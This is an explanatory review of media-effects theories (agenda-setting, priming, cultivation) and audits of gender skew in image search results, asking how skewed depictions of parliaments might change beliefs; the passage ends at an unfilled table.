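# Do skewed image results change what people believe about who holds power, and how can the harm from AI systems be measured?

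## What do agenda-setting, priming and cultivation research say about skewed depictions?

People now commonly use image search engines and image generators to find out what something looks like, and the results often show a group holding a job or office more or less often than it really does. Suppose a person searches for images of a parliament and sees nine men and one woman. Does that change their idea of who sits in parliaments? Researchers who study newspapers and television have worked on similar questions since the late 1960s, and several of their theories are relevant here. But the theories concern different beliefs, so the images could change one belief without changing another.

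The ten pictures can be either retrieved or generated. A search engine retrieves existing images and ranks them by how well their captions, surrounding text and contents match the query, often using what earlier users clicked. The results may show more men because photographers took more pictures of men, websites labelled more men as politicians, or the search engine ranked pictures of men higher. A generative model uses a written prompt to produce new pictures of people who don't exist. Its developer has trained it on a very large number of captioned images, and where the prompt leaves something open, such as the politician's sex, the output depends on the patterns in those images and on any corrections the developer has added. A user can open the page that a retrieved photograph came from, but a generated picture has no such page. Someone who only glances at the results sees ten faces in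 both cases.

Women make up 10 percent of the people shown on this page, which is their displayed share. Whether that share is skewed depends on the benchmark it is compared with. If the benchmark is seats in the parliament and women hold 30 percent of them, the skew (displayed share minus benchmark) is minus 20 percentage points. If the benchmark is an even split of men and women, the skew is minus 40 points. If women hold only 10 percent of the seats and seats are the benchmark, there is no skew. The estimated share is the percentage of seats the user believes women hold. Only some of the older theories predict that the estimated share will change.

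### Agenda-setting

Agenda-setting is the effect of media attention on which issues people think are important. McCombs and Shaw introduced the idea to research in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972). During the 1968 US presidential campaign, they interviewed 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not yet firmly chosen a candidate. They asked each voter to name the main issues, regardless of what the candidates were saying, and measured how much prominence each issue got in the newspapers, magazines and evening news programmes that served those voters. The voters' priorities closely matched the media's. In most comparisons, they matched the news as a whole more closely than news about the voter's preferred party, which was evidence against the idea that people take in only what suits them. McCombs and Shaw noted that these correlations do not prove an agenda-setting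 effect.

Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw took their most quoted line from the political scientist Bernard Cohen, who wrote that the press was often unsuccessful in telling people what to think but was "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about".

Better causal evidence came a decade later. For *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs*, Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982) paid residents of New Haven, Connecticut, to watch the evening news in converted offices at Yale on four consecutive days. The researchers had edited the recordings without telling the viewers. In the larger of two experiments, one group saw repeated stories about weaknesses in US defences, another saw stories about pollution, and a third saw stories about inflation. A day after the last broadcast, the defence and pollution groups rated the problem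 featured in their broadcasts as more important than they had at the start. The inflation group's rating did not change, probably because its members had already put inflation near the top of the scale.

The mechanism is less clear than the effect. Viewers who remembered more of the stories did not shift more, so learning facts was a poor explanation. Viewers who argued with the stories in their heads shifted less, and they tended to know more about politics. Researchers usually expect effects to fade over days or weeks. For example, *A Matter of Perspective?* (Geiß, 2022) counts news from the 14 days before an interview and gives the oldest day one-fourteenth of the weight of the most recent. Those choices are modelling assumptions.

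Classic agenda-setting fits the parliament page badly. These studies track how important people consider an issue, and ten portraits are not obviously about one. A user who notices that nine of them show men might come to think women's representation is a more pressing problem, but a user who doesn't notice has no new issue in mind. Either can happen without changing the user's estimate of women's share of parliament, which in Cohen's terms is a matter of what to think rather than what to think about.

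### Attributes, the second level

A later version of the theory is much more relevant to depictions of groups. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004), in *Agenda-Setting Research*, call an issue or a candidate an "object" and point out that every object has attributes. Journalists have room for only a few of them. Second-level or attribute agenda-setting is the effect of that selection on which attributes come to mind when people think about the object.

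One of the studies they review is King's study of the 1994 election for mayor of Taipei. King sorted what three newspapers wrote about the candidates into 12 categories of attributes and compared the result with voters' images of the same candidates. What the papers stressed about ability, experience, leadership and political style was also prominent in the voters' images. But whether voters thought well or badly of a candidate on those points depended more on their age, education, ethnicity and party than on which media they had used.

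On the parliament page, the object is "a member of parliament" and the attributes are whatever the pictures have in common: male, perhaps grey-haired, perhaps in a dark suit. If attribute agenda-setting applies here, the user's mental picture of a politician should become more male. This extends the theory, since the Taipei study and most others like it dealt with named candidates or public issues, not a whole category of people. The prediction is also about which attributes are prominent in the user's mind, not how common the user thinks they are. Someone who describes a typical member of parliament as a man in a suit may still give the right percentage of men when asked.

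Researchers still disagree about whether second-level, or attribute, agenda-setting is just framing by another name. To frame an issue is to select some aspects of it in a way that promotes a particular reading of what the problem is, who caused it or what to do about it. Weaver and his co-authors see a large overlap. Scheufele (2000), in *Agenda-Setting, Priming, and Framing Revisited*, argues that the two should be kept apart because agenda-setting makes things easier to retrieve from memory, while framing changes how people interpret what they read. The distinction matters a good deal for news stories. It seems to matter less for a bare page of portraits, which doesn't explain why nine of the ten are men, because attribute agenda-setting requires only repetition.

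### Two kinds of priming

Issue priming is the effect of media attention on which considerations people use when they judge leaders or policies. Iyengar and Kinder gave the standard formulation in 1987, which Scheufele quotes: the media affect "the standards by which governments, policies and candidates for public office are judged". Suppose a voter's overall rating of a president is

*a* × (rating on the economy) + *b* × (rating on defence).

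Issue priming changes the weights *a* and *b*, whereas a persuasive news story changes one of the ratings. If an international crisis fills the news, the voter may judge the president mainly on the handling of that crisis and give little weight to a bad economy.

The New Haven experiments also tested this. Participants rated Jimmy Carter, who had just lost the 1980 election, on eight problems and overall. In most comparisons, the rating on a problem was more closely related to the overall rating among people who had watched stories about that problem. In the smaller experiment, the pattern reversed for ratings of Carter's competence, and Iyengar and colleagues call the evidence "considerable, if imperfect". They explain the effect through spreading activation, in which activating one concept in memory also makes linked concepts easier to recall for a while. On this account, after a week of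 stories about weak defences, defence came to mind more easily when the questionnaire asked about Carter.

The effect lasted at least a day in New Haven, and it may also build up with repeated exposure. *Priming Effects in Complex Information Environments*, a case study of presidential approval during the 1990–91 Persian Gulf Crisis, tracked daily opinion and found signs that cumulative exposure to the news mattered as well as recent exposure. It also suggests that coverage can change which ideas seem applicable to a judgement, not only which ones come easily to mind.

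For the parliament page, issue priming would mean that women's representation counts for more when the user next rates the parliament or the government. Two users might both guess that women hold 30 percent of the seats but rate the parliament differently, because only one of them now treats the figure as relevant. As with agenda-setting, the effect depends largely on whether the page brings women's representation to mind, and many users could scroll past nine men in suits without thinking about it.

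Media researchers also use "priming" for an effect that doesn't involve issues. In stereotype priming, a depiction temporarily activates a group stereotype, which then influences the next judgement. Power, Murphy and Coover (1996), in *Priming Prejudice*, gave participants either a stereotypic or a counter-stereotypic portrayal of an African American man, then asked about other African American men in real news stories. These included Rodney King, the motorist whom Los Angeles police officers beat in 1991, and Magic Johnson, the basketball player who announced that year that he had HIV. Participants given the counter-stereotypic portrayal were more likely to attribute what happened to these men to circumstances, even though the portrayal was not evidence about either case. A second study used portrayals of women.

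Priming does not require learning. The depiction activates a stereotype already in memory, and the stereotype's influence weakens as the activation fades. Researchers differ on how long "short-term" is, but they do not mean years. A user who has just seen image results showing nine male politicians and one woman, and then reads about a woman running for office, might find her a less natural fit for the job without changing their estimate of the share of politicians who are women. But the one woman in the results is a counter-stereotypic portrayal among mostly stereotypic ones, and it is hard to derive from the theory which influence should be stronger.

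### Cultivation

Cultivation is the gradual shift of people's beliefs about society towards the picture that media repeatedly show. Gerbner and colleagues describe the research programme, which began in 1967, in Bryant and Zillmann's *Media Effects* (2002). Each year, researchers code a week of television drama, recording who appears and what happens to them. They then survey people using questions whose answers differ between television and reality, and compare heavy viewers with light viewers of similar age, education, income and so on. They treat it as evidence of cultivation if heavy viewers lean further towards the "television answer". For instance, old people were scarce in television drama, and heavy viewers were more likely to believe that there were fewer old people than 20 years before, although the elderly population was growing fast.

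Gerbner and his co-authors used cultivation to describe the cumulative effect of years of exposure to a whole system of programmes with similar casts and plots. *Cultivation and the dual process of dangerous and competitive worldviews* (Abdallah and Jöckel, 2022) repeats Morgan and Shanahan's phrase that cultivation is about "the bucket, not the drops". In that comparison, one page of search results is a single drop. The theory also predicts mainstreaming, in which heavy viewers from different backgrounds end up with more similar views than light viewers from those same backgrounds. Applied to image results, this predicts that people who start with very different ideas of how many women sit in parliament will converge if they all see a great many pictures with the same skew.

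Cultivation researchers distinguish first-order from second-order judgements. A first-order judgement is an estimate of a frequency or probability, such as the percentage of police officers in the workforce, an example from *Specific Situations or Specific People?* (Meltzer and Schnauber, 2015). A second-order judgement concerns values and general beliefs, such as the conviction that the world is a mean and dangerous place. A changed estimate of the percentage of seats that women hold is closest to a first-order judgement, and cultivation is the older theory that applies to it most directly. Early researchers supposed that wrong first-order judgements led to wrong second-order ones, but Meltzer and Schnauber note that nobody has clearly demonstrated the link. A page of pictures could lower someone's estimate of how many women hold office without making that person more inclined to think that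 women don't belong there.

The leading account of how people form first-order judgements, by the psychologist L. J. Shrum, holds that they use the availability heuristic, judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. People who are asked for a percentage seldom work it out carefully. Heavy viewers easily recall examples from television, so their estimates shift towards what television shows. This shift is smaller when people think carefully about their answers, and it should also shrink when something reminds them that their examples came from a screen. Second-order beliefs seem instead to form during viewing and to depend more on how absorbed the viewer was.

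If people form an estimate when they are asked, from whatever comes to mind, then ten faces seen a minute earlier might change it without years of television. An experimenter who shows one page of image results and immediately asks for a percentage is measuring the outcome cultivation researchers study, but over the short timescale used in priming research. A shift in the estimate would fit the availability account, but it would fit equally well with the user having taken the ten pictures as evidence and learned from them. It would demonstrate cultivation only if it grew with exposure and lasted.

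In the 1970s and 1980s men outnumbered women on US television by three to one, but Gerbner and colleagues do not think heavy viewers underestimated the number of women in the country. Viewers could see for themselves how many women there were. However, television showed women in a narrow range of roles, and most groups of heavy viewers scored higher on a scale of sexist attitudes. Few people meet members of parliament in daily life, so experience may do much less to correct a false impression of a legislature. This is conjecture, but it can be tested. If it is right, skewed pictures should change estimates less for jobs whose holders people meet all the time, such as teachers or shop assistants, than for offices they know only from a screen.

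The size of these effects in newspapers and television is a separate question. Researchers can use experiments on image results to distinguish between the theories only if they measure more than one of the outcomes below.

| Theory | What should change in a user who sees nine men and one woman | Process | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting, first level | Women's representation seems a more important issue, if the user notices the imbalance | Attention makes the issue prominent; people who argue back resist | Days to weeks |
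| Agenda-setting, second level | "Male" becomes a more prominent part of the user's picture of a politician | Repetition makes the attribute easier to call to mind | Days to weeks |
| Issue priming | Women's representation counts for more in the user's rating of the parliament | A consideration within easy reach gets more weight | At least a day, possibly building up |
| Stereotype priming | The user judges the next woman in politics more in line with the stereotype | The depiction activates a stereotype already in memory | Short, then fades |
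| Cultivation | The estimated share drifts towards the displayed share, most of all in heavy users | Examples pile up in memory and come to mind when someone asks for a number | Months to years |

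## How strong are those effects in newspapers and television?

A correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, from minus 1 (one always falls as the other rises) through 0 (no relation) to plus 1 (a perfect match). In Chapel Hill, McCombs and Shaw compared the share of news coverage given to each campaign issue with how often voters named that issue. The correlation was 0.967 for prominent news items and 0.979 for less prominent ones. Correlations that high are very rare in research on human behaviour.

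The Chapel Hill correlations also rest on only five issues: foreign policy, law and order, fiscal policy, public welfare and civil rights. McCombs and Shaw added up the news from nine outlets and the answers of 100 voters, then compared two lists of five numbers. Of the 120 ways to order five issues, five either match a given order exactly or swap one pair of neighbours, which gives a rank correlation of at least 0.9. A random order would therefore reach 0.9 about 4 percent of the time. Chance is a poor explanation of the match, but five issues are too few to distinguish a very strong relationship from a merely strong one. The match also varied by outlet. For prominent items, the correlation was 0.96 for the *New York Times*, 0.63 for CBS and only 0.30 each for *Time* and *Newsweek*.

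A correlation for a whole town doesn't show what happened to the individuals in it. A town could have two newspapers with equal readership, one covering only war and the other only crime, with neither mentioning farming. If every reader of the war paper named crime as the main issue, and every reader of the crime paper named war, the town's priorities would match its total news coverage perfectly. Yet no reader would have named the issue their own paper covered. Statisticians call a correlation between groups or totals an ecological correlation, and it may not hold for individuals. Chapel Hill was surely not like this town, but the correlation alone can't rule it out.

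It can't show what caused the match either. Voters and editors might have been responding to the same events. McCombs and Shaw replied that few voters see a presidential campaign at first hand, and that what they hear from friends mostly comes from the news. Editors might also have been following their audience's interests, but five of the nine outlets were national and none of the other four was based in Chapel Hill. This second reply is more convincing than the first, because a voter in 1968 with a son of draft age did not need a newspaper to start worrying about Vietnam. A review of three decades of research by Weaver and colleagues found mixed but mostly positive results for whole agendas, especially on issues remote from daily life, as one would expect if personal experience competes with the news.

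Later studies found a lower figure. Wanta and Ghanem's *Effects of Agenda-Setting* (2007) and *A Meta-Analysis of News Media's Public Agenda-Setting Effects* (2019) by Luo, Burley and colleagues are meta-analyses, which average the results of many studies. Both found an average correlation of about 0.5. If voters ranked five issues in the media's order but swapped the first with the third and the fourth with the fifth, the rank correlation would be 0.5. The two rankings would be clearly similar but far from identical. Wanta and Ghanem pooled studies that compared whole agendas, as the Chapel Hill study did, so their average has the same limits.

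### Whole agendas and single readers

Studies that compare whole agendas nearly always support agenda-setting, while studies that follow individuals often find small effects, no effects, or effects only under certain conditions. To test how much of this difference comes from the method, Geiß analysed the same data using five study designs. The data came from the German election campaigns of 2009, 2013 and 2017. They included 24,463 news stories from six national newspapers and four television channels, and 21,537 telephone interviews in which people named the most important problem facing the country. Geiß sorted the stories and the answers into the same 23 issues. For each design, he estimated people's exposure to the news in four ways, some more precise than others, which made 20 tests.

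All 20 supported agenda-setting, but the size of the effect varied widely. The third column below shows the predicted rise from a starting point of 10 percent if exposure goes up by ten stories. The 10 percent is either the share of people who name an issue or the chance that one person names it. The last column shows the share of the variation in people's answers that news exposure accounts for.

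| What Geiß compared | Whose answers | Predicted rise (percentage points) | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total coverage of each issue and the share of people naming it | Everyone's, combined | 10 to 17 | 24 to 28% |
| The same, day by day | Everyone's, combined | 1 to 2 | 1% or less |
| A person's exposure and that person's answer | Each individual's | 5 to 9 | 2 to 3% |
| Average exposure between two interviews and the share of people who switched to the issue | Everyone's, combined | 3 to 4 | 9 to 12% |
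| A person's exposure between two interviews and whether that person switched to the issue | Each individual's | 2 to 5 | Under 1% |

Much of the gap comes from noise. A person's answer about the country's most important problem may depend on a conversation that morning or an unpaid bill. These influences make individuals hard to predict, but they largely cancel out in an average. Suppose heavy coverage raises everyone's chance of naming crime from 10 to 15 percent. Knowing about the coverage barely helps predict any one person's answer, since 85 percent still name something else, but in a population of 20,000, 1,000 more people name crime. Geiß therefore warns against comparing the explained variation from different designs, and adds that a modest figure for individuals can go with large consequences for the public as a whole. An ecological correlation may also account for some of the gap.

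The figures fall further when studies follow the same people over time, partly because this method removes stable differences that affect both what people read and what they worry about. It is therefore a stricter test of cause. The effects on individuals were also weaker in the 2013 and 2017 elections than in 2009, but they were weakest in 2013, so the three elections don't establish a steady decline. On Twitter, *Who Is Affecting Who* found an average correlation of only 0.20 between the media's agenda and the individual agendas of 72,344 users.

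In experiments on image results, researchers usually ask individuals about their beliefs. Based on Geiß's figures, the pictures could explain only 2 or 3 percent of the differences between people's answers and still shift the average enough to matter, so the shift in the average is the more useful number.

### The altered newscasts

Iyengar and colleagues could be much surer about cause because they decided which stories people saw. In the smaller of their New Haven experiments, 13 people watched several evenings of otherwise ordinary news that included four stories about weak US defences, totalling 18 minutes. This group ranked defence sixth of eight national problems beforehand and second, behind inflation, afterwards. Defence's rank stayed about the same among the 15 people in the control group. In the larger experiment, defence rose from sixth to fourth among people who saw defence stories,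 and pollution rose from fifth to second among those who saw pollution stories.

Rankings can exaggerate a change when several problems have similar scores. The underlying scale ran from 4 to 20. After adjustment for starting scores, the defence group in the smaller experiment finished about 1.7 points above the control group, a noticeable effect for 18 minutes of television. Inflation, the only problem that showed no change, started at an average of 18.5 out of 20.

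The two experiments had only 72 participants in total. The researchers also randomly assigned whole viewing sessions of five to ten people, rather than individuals, to each version of the news. People who watch together may chat and influence one another, so 15 viewers in three sessions provide less evidence than 15 people who watched alone.

Small samples are an even bigger problem for the evidence on issue priming, which depends on comparing correlations. The correlation between Carter's rating on pollution and his overall rating was 0.63 among the 14 people who saw the pollution stories and 0.42 among the others. But with only 14 people, the 95 percent confidence interval around 0.63 runs from about 0.1 to nearly 0.9. In the larger experiment, eight of nine such comparisons favoured priming, which is some evidence for the effect, though the comparisons overlap because they use the same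 people. Iyengar, Peters and Kinder then ran two more experiments and reported strong support for both effects. Priming was stronger when the news portrayed the president as responsible for the problem.

Kobayashi, Miura and Inamasu (2017), in *Media Priming Effect*, tried to repeat that 1984 follow-up work in a preregistered experiment, meaning that they published their plan before collecting data. They showed Japanese students news about US military bases in Okinawa, asked them to rate the prime minister, and found no statistically significant priming. FORRT's *The evening news and presidential evaluations*, an entry in the open-science group's atlas of replications, lists no other attempt, so this classic result has no recorded successful replication. One failure, in another country and with another issue, doesn't prove that the original effect was due to chance.

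### Is issue priming really learning?

Even a reliable rise in the correlation might not be priming. Suppose that after a week of defence news, voters' ratings of the president on defence match their overall ratings more closely. They may now be basing their overall ratings more on defence, which is priming. Or voters who already like the president may conclude, when the news brings up defence, that the president must be handling it well, which political scientists call projection. Hart and Middleton point out in *Priming Under Fire* that the usual evidence for media priming fits projection equally well.

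In *Learning and Opinion Change, Not Priming*, Lenz (2009) makes a broader case against priming. During the 2000 US presidential campaign, for example, George W. Bush proposed letting workers invest some of their Social Security contributions in the stock market, and Al Gore opposed it. As the campaign went on, voters' views on the proposal became more closely related to which candidate they preferred. Priming would mean that voters gave their existing views on Social Security more weight when choosing a candidate. Lenz argues instead that the news taught some voters where the candidates stood, and many of them then adopted the position of the candidate they already preferred, which could happen without any change in the weight they gave the issue.

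To tell these explanations apart, researchers need a panel study, which interviews the same people more than once. If voters were primed, the views they held before the coverage should predict their later choice of candidate better than they predicted their earlier one. If voters followed their candidate, their earlier choice should predict how their views change. Lenz reanalysed four well-known cases in this way and found little evidence of priming. Most studies that interviewed people only once cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

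*Issue Priming Revisited: Susceptible Voters and Detectable Effects* (2017) objects that Lenz's analyses largely excluded people who, in at least one interview, did not report voting for a major party or intending to. The article puts them back, arguing that they are the voters most open to priming. The objection is fair, since undecided voters, unlike those who already have a candidate, have no position to copy. It also narrows the claim from an effect on the public in general to an effect on a minority of voters.

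*Priming Predispositions and Changing Policy Positions* (Tesler, 2015) suggests how both sides could be right. People hold some attitudes, such as party loyalty and religious commitment, firmly and often from early in life. News about a related subject doesn't change these attitudes, but it can make people rely on them more, which is called priming. Most people hold views on particular policies much more loosely, and when a policy gets attention they tend to change their view of it to fit what they already believe.

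Tesler's account is about political opinions, but it suggests a prediction for the parliament page. Few people have a firm idea of what percentage of seats women hold, so a page of pictures should change that belief easily. Stereotypes about who makes a natural leader form much earlier in life, so the same page would be more likely to activate them than to alter them.

### Cultivation and the problem of third variables

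Cultivation researchers usually correlate individual people's viewing with their beliefs, and the correlations are much lower. *Two Decades of Cultivation Research* (Morgan and Shanahan, 1997) put the average at about 0.09. *Television, Continuity, and Change* (Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan, 2021), a meta-analysis covering five decades of studies, put it at about 0.11. At a correlation of 0.11, about 53 of every 100 people in the heavier-viewing half of a population would also be in the half whose beliefs more closely match what television shows, compared with 47 of every 100 in the lighter-viewing half.

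The effects of cultivation and agenda-setting may be fairly close in size, even though the correlation is 0.11 for cultivation and averages 0.5 for agenda-setting. The 0.5 describes whole audiences. When Geiß looked at individuals instead, the variation explained by agenda-setting fell from about a quarter to 2 or 3 percent. A correlation of 0.11 corresponds to about 1 percent.

Cultivation researchers have another reason to think their figure is too low. Light viewers also watch some television, and they live among people who watch a lot of it. Comparing heavy and light viewers misses any effect television has had on both groups. The argument is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test, because a small difference could mean either that television has little influence or that it influences both groups to a similar degree. The same difficulty would arise with image search if nearly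 everyone saw similar skewed results.

The oldest dispute is about whether television causes the difference. Doob and Macdonald (1979), in *Television Viewing and Fear of Victimization*, surveyed people in parts of Toronto with high and low crime rates. Heavy viewers were more afraid of crime, but they also tended to live where there was more of it. Once Doob and Macdonald took the neighbourhood's crime rate into account, the overall relationship between viewing and fear disappeared. Local crime caused fear and also went along with heavy viewing. Fear could also increase viewing, since people who are afraid to go out spend more evenings at home.

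Hirsch (1980), in *The "Scary World" of the Nonviewer*, reanalysed national survey data that Gerbner's team had used. The team had generally controlled for age, education and similar characteristics one at a time. When Hirsch controlled for several at once, most of the relationship between viewing and beliefs disappeared, and people who watched no television were more fearful than light viewers. Gerbner's team responded with the idea of mainstreaming. If television strengthens a belief in one group and weakens it in another, the two effects can cancel out in the average even though both are real. This is logically sound, but critics could reasonably object that almost any pattern would fit the theory unless researchers predicted which groups would move in which direction.

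Experiments avoid the third-variable problem by randomly assigning what people see, but researchers cannot randomly assign people to watch television for ten years. They therefore have good causal evidence about the effects of short exposure and much weaker evidence about the effects of long exposure, which cultivation theory is meant to explain.

### Race in crime news

Experiments on crime news come closer to the case of image results, because they change only who appears in a picture. In *Prime Suspects*, Gilliam and Iyengar (2000) inserted a crime report into a local television newscast and showed the newscast to Los Angeles residents. Some viewers saw a photograph of a Black suspect, and others saw a white suspect who was the same man with his skin colour digitally altered. A third group saw the report without a picture of a suspect, and a fourth saw no crime report.

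White viewers who saw the Black suspect became somewhat more supportive of harsh punishment and more negative about Black people, but Black viewers did not. More than 60 percent of the people who watched the version without a suspect remembered seeing one, and about 70 percent of those remembered him as Black. They could not have learned that from the report, so they must have supplied it from what they already believed or had seen elsewhere. This is strong evidence that a stereotype was in place before the experiment began. It is also a reason to read the photograph's effect as stereotype priming, since one suspect in one crime is hardly evidence about a whole group.

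Later studies tested political messages rather than crime news. In *The Race Card* (2001), Tali Mendelberg argued that racial cues work best when they are implicit, as when an advertisement about crime shows a Black man but never mentions race. She argued that white voters reject messages that mention race openly because they recognise them as a breach of the norm of equality. Huber and Lapinski (2006), in *The "Race Card" Revisited*, found implicit appeals no more effective than explicit ones. In the experiments reported in *The Changing Norms of Racial Political Rhetoric and the End of Racial Priming*, Valentino, Neuner and Vandenbroek (2018) similarly found that racial attitudes were about as closely linked to white Americans' political opinions after an explicit appeal as after an implicit one.

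Researchers have repeatedly found that white Americans' racial attitudes are related to their political opinions, so the disagreement is mostly over which cues activate those attitudes. But priming can't add much to a stereotype that already influences someone's judgements all the time, and an experiment will then find no difference between people who saw a picture and people who didn't. A null result could therefore mean either that the stereotype has no influence or that its influence is constant.

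### The failures in social priming

Psychologists have a separate literature on priming, and parts of it have failed to replicate. In the best-known study, *Automaticity of Social Behavior* (Bargh, Chen and Burrows, 1996), students put scrambled sentences in order. Those whose sentences contained words associated with old age, such as "wrinkle" and "Florida", then walked down the corridor more slowly than the others, apparently without having noticed the theme. *Behavioral Priming* (Doyen and colleagues, 2012) repeated the experiment with more participants, timed them with infrared sensors, and found no effect. In a second experiment, the effect returned when the people running the sessions expected the primed students to walk slowly, which suggests that the experimenters had influenced the result.

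Other well-known effects of this kind also failed to replicate, and researchers now often treat social priming as a warning about small samples and flexible analysis. Some other priming findings are solid. For example, people recognise the word "nurse" a little faster after reading "doctor". Framing effects have also held up well, according to the Experimental Philosophy Blog. Researchers once cited priming and framing together as evidence that barely noticeable influences sway people's judgements, but the two should now be considered separately.

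Media priming differs from the walking study in two ways. People in New Haven watched many minutes of news that they could describe, whereas the students had supposedly not noticed what the words had in common. The outcome in New Haven was also much more closely related to the cue, since news about defence is directly relevant to judging the president's record on defence. The word "Florida" has only a distant connection to walking speed. The failed studies tested that distant connection, so they don't refute media priming.

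The failed replications in social psychology weaken the case for media priming. Media researchers explained their results with the same idea of activation spreading through memory, and they can no longer cite social psychology's dramatic findings as proof of how far it spreads. The early media experiments also had some of the same faults, including groups of about 15 people and no preregistered analysis plans. The stereotype-priming experiments fall somewhere between the New Haven news experiments and those in social psychology. Participants saw the portrayal plainly, as they did the news in New Haven, but then judged a different person, about whom the portrayal gave no information. A large preregistered experiment would be much better evidence about the effect of a page of nine men and one woman than either the early successes or the later failures.

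## How far do image search and image generators depart from reality?

An experiment with a page of nine men and one woman would reveal little about everyday searching unless real pages look similar. Researchers check this by auditing the systems, sending queries under controlled conditions and recording the results. Most audits find that women make up less than half of the people in the pictures. Whether that departs from reality depends a good deal on the system and the benchmark.

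### How an audit works

Choosing the search queries takes judgement. Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015), in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, started with occupations for which the US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the percentage of women. They dropped jobs without an obvious search term, such as "miscellaneous media and communication workers", and jobs whose names reveal the worker's sex, such as "seamstress". In many languages the word for "politician" is grammatically masculine or feminine, which could skew the results. Rohrbach, Makhortykh and Sydorova (2026), in *The Prevalence and Consequences of Women's Algorithmic Underrepresentation*, therefore searched for the name of each parliamentary chamber followed by the local word for "person".

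The next step is to collect images while keeping everything except the query constant. Search engines may adjust results to a user's location and history, and two identical users can still get different pages for no apparent reason. For *Representativeness and face-ism*, Ulloa, Richter and colleagues (2022) ran 240 automated browsers on Google, Bing, Baidu and Yandex. The browsers had no search history, sent each query at the same moment from three locations, and repeated it ten times. Gender-neutral searches such as "person" returned fewer women than men. This setup imitates someone using a private browser window, so it doesn't capture the effects of personal history. Researchers also need to repeat prompts when they study a generator, because the same prompt produces a different picture each time.

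Then someone has to label the people in the pictures. Kay and colleagues paid three workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to label each image, and used the majority's answer. Larger audits mostly use software, such as Amazon's Rekognition or the open-source program DeepFace. Researchers also have to decide which people to count. Ulloa and colleagues excluded pictures with more than one face, while Rohrbach and colleagues counted everyone the software detected. Kay and colleagues dropped hairdressers because most of the pictures also showed a client, and workers asked to pick out the hairdresser might have relied on the stereotypes the audit was meant to measure.

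Finally, the researchers calculate the displayed share and compare it with a benchmark.

### The limits of labelling

The gender labels in these audits record how a person looks to a rater or a program, not how they identify, and most audits use only two categories. Generated people have no gender identity to mislabel, but their labels still depend on hair, clothes and make-up.

Errors in labelling gender distort an audit most when they affect one gender more than the other. According to tests that Rohrbach and colleagues cite, Rekognition correctly labels about 95 percent of women and 99 percent of men, among people who are not transgender. If 30 percent of the people in a set of pictures were women, the software would label 0.95 × 30 + 0.01 × 70 = 29.2 percent as women, which is close to the true share. But commercial programs do worse on women and on people who aren't white, and in some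 tests their accuracy was only about 80 percent. If the software recognised only 80 percent of the women, the measured share would be 24.7 percent, and the audit would show a skew of about five points that did not exist. Rohrbach and colleagues checked 300 images by hand and found close agreement with the software, but a check on the whole sample can miss larger errors in particular countries.

Race is harder to label than gender. Rohrbach and colleagues left it out of their audits because they would have had to guess it from faces and had no benchmark, since governments seldom publish legislators' ethnic backgrounds. Audits that do label race often use very broad categories. *Prompting Away Stereotypes* (Raza, Powers and colleagues, 2025) calculated percentages only among people labelled Asian, Black or white. Lighting and make-up affect measurements of skin tone, though it seems more objective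 than race. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestrio, 2026), generated women often wore blush, which made their measured skin tone darker.

### Search results for jobs

Kay and colleagues downloaded the top 100 Google images for each job in July 2013 and kept the 45 jobs with enough usable pictures. The pictures overstated the share of men in jobs that men dominate, but were close to the true share in jobs that women dominate. The researchers attribute this to a general shortage of women in the pictures and a slight exaggeration of whichever sex is more common in the job. Both lower the share of women shown among engineers, for example, but they roughly cancel out among nurses. The evidence for the exaggeration was weaker than for the shortage.

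For a job in which women are half of the workforce, Kay and colleagues reported that women made up about 45 percent of the people shown in image results (95 percent confidence interval 39 to 48), though their model's own estimate works out at 43.5 percent. Raters found people of the less common sex in a job slightly less professional-looking and less appropriate, and many of the female construction workers were sexualised caricatures. These findings describe Google in 2013 and may not apply to its current results.

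For *Online images amplify gender bias* (2024), Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues collected the top 100 Google images in August 2020 for each of 3,495 categories, including jobs and social roles such as "neighbour", and paid 6,392 people to label the faces. They scored each category from −1 (all women) through 0 (an even split) to 1 (all men). For 685 occupations, they could compare the images with US labour statistics for 2019. The average score was 0.15 for the images and 0.08 for the workforce. This means that, on average, women made up 42.5 percent of the faces and 46 percent of the workers, a skew of minus 3.5 percentage points. These averages give every occupation equal weight, however few people work in it.

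To compare images with text, Guilbeault and colleagues measured how often Google News articles used the name of a category near words for women or for men, then rescaled the results so that the most male category scored 1 and the most female −1. Across the categories they could compare, the average score was 0.14 for images and 0.03 for text, so they concluded that male bias is more than four times stronger in images. That ratio depends on the rescaling, because the text score doesn't measure a percentage of people, but they found the same general pattern with other methods.

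The finding that images are more skewed than text also depends on treating an even split between men and women as the benchmark. On a scale where 0 is an even split and positive scores lean male, the text for the 685 occupations averaged 0, the workforce 0.08 and the images 0.15. Compared with the workforce, the text was too female by about as much as the images were too male. The images were also closer than the text to public opinion. They scored 0.025 more male than the answers of 2,500 people who were asked which gender they associated with each category, while the text scored 0.084 less male. If people already link jobs with men almost as strongly as the images do, the images may do more to maintain beliefs than to change them.

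Pictures can show a group in its true proportion and still mislead in other ways. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, found that women look younger than men in Google's pictures of jobs and social roles, and in pictures and videos from several other sites. Mistaken age labels can't fully explain the gap, because it also appears in collections of celebrity photographs where people's real ages are recorded. Women were on average 6.5 years younger than men on the film database IMDb and about 3 years younger on Wikipedia.

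Across the US workforce, men and women don't clearly differ in age. The census doesn't give ages by sex for each occupation, so Guilbeault and colleagues compared whole industries. In sales, for instance, women were older than men in every census year they examined, yet the men were older in Google's images. The celebrity photographs are weaker evidence of distortion, because famous actresses may really be younger on average than famous actors. The age gap in Google's results was larger for high-status jobs, but the correlation was tiny (0.08).

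### Searches for parliaments

Rohrbach and colleagues twice audited image searches like the one in the parliament example. In August 2023 they searched Google Images for 84 parliamentary chambers in 56 countries, using a local internet address and each country's main language. They collected the first 75 images for each chamber, for a total of 6,363 images containing 58,343 people. On average, women made up 29.2 percent of the people in an image for lower or single chambers and 28.1 percent for upper chambers.

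These figures show how the same results can be skewed by one benchmark and accurate by another. Women held 26.7 percent of parliamentary seats worldwide:

| Benchmark for lower and single chambers | Benchmark share | Displayed share | Skew |
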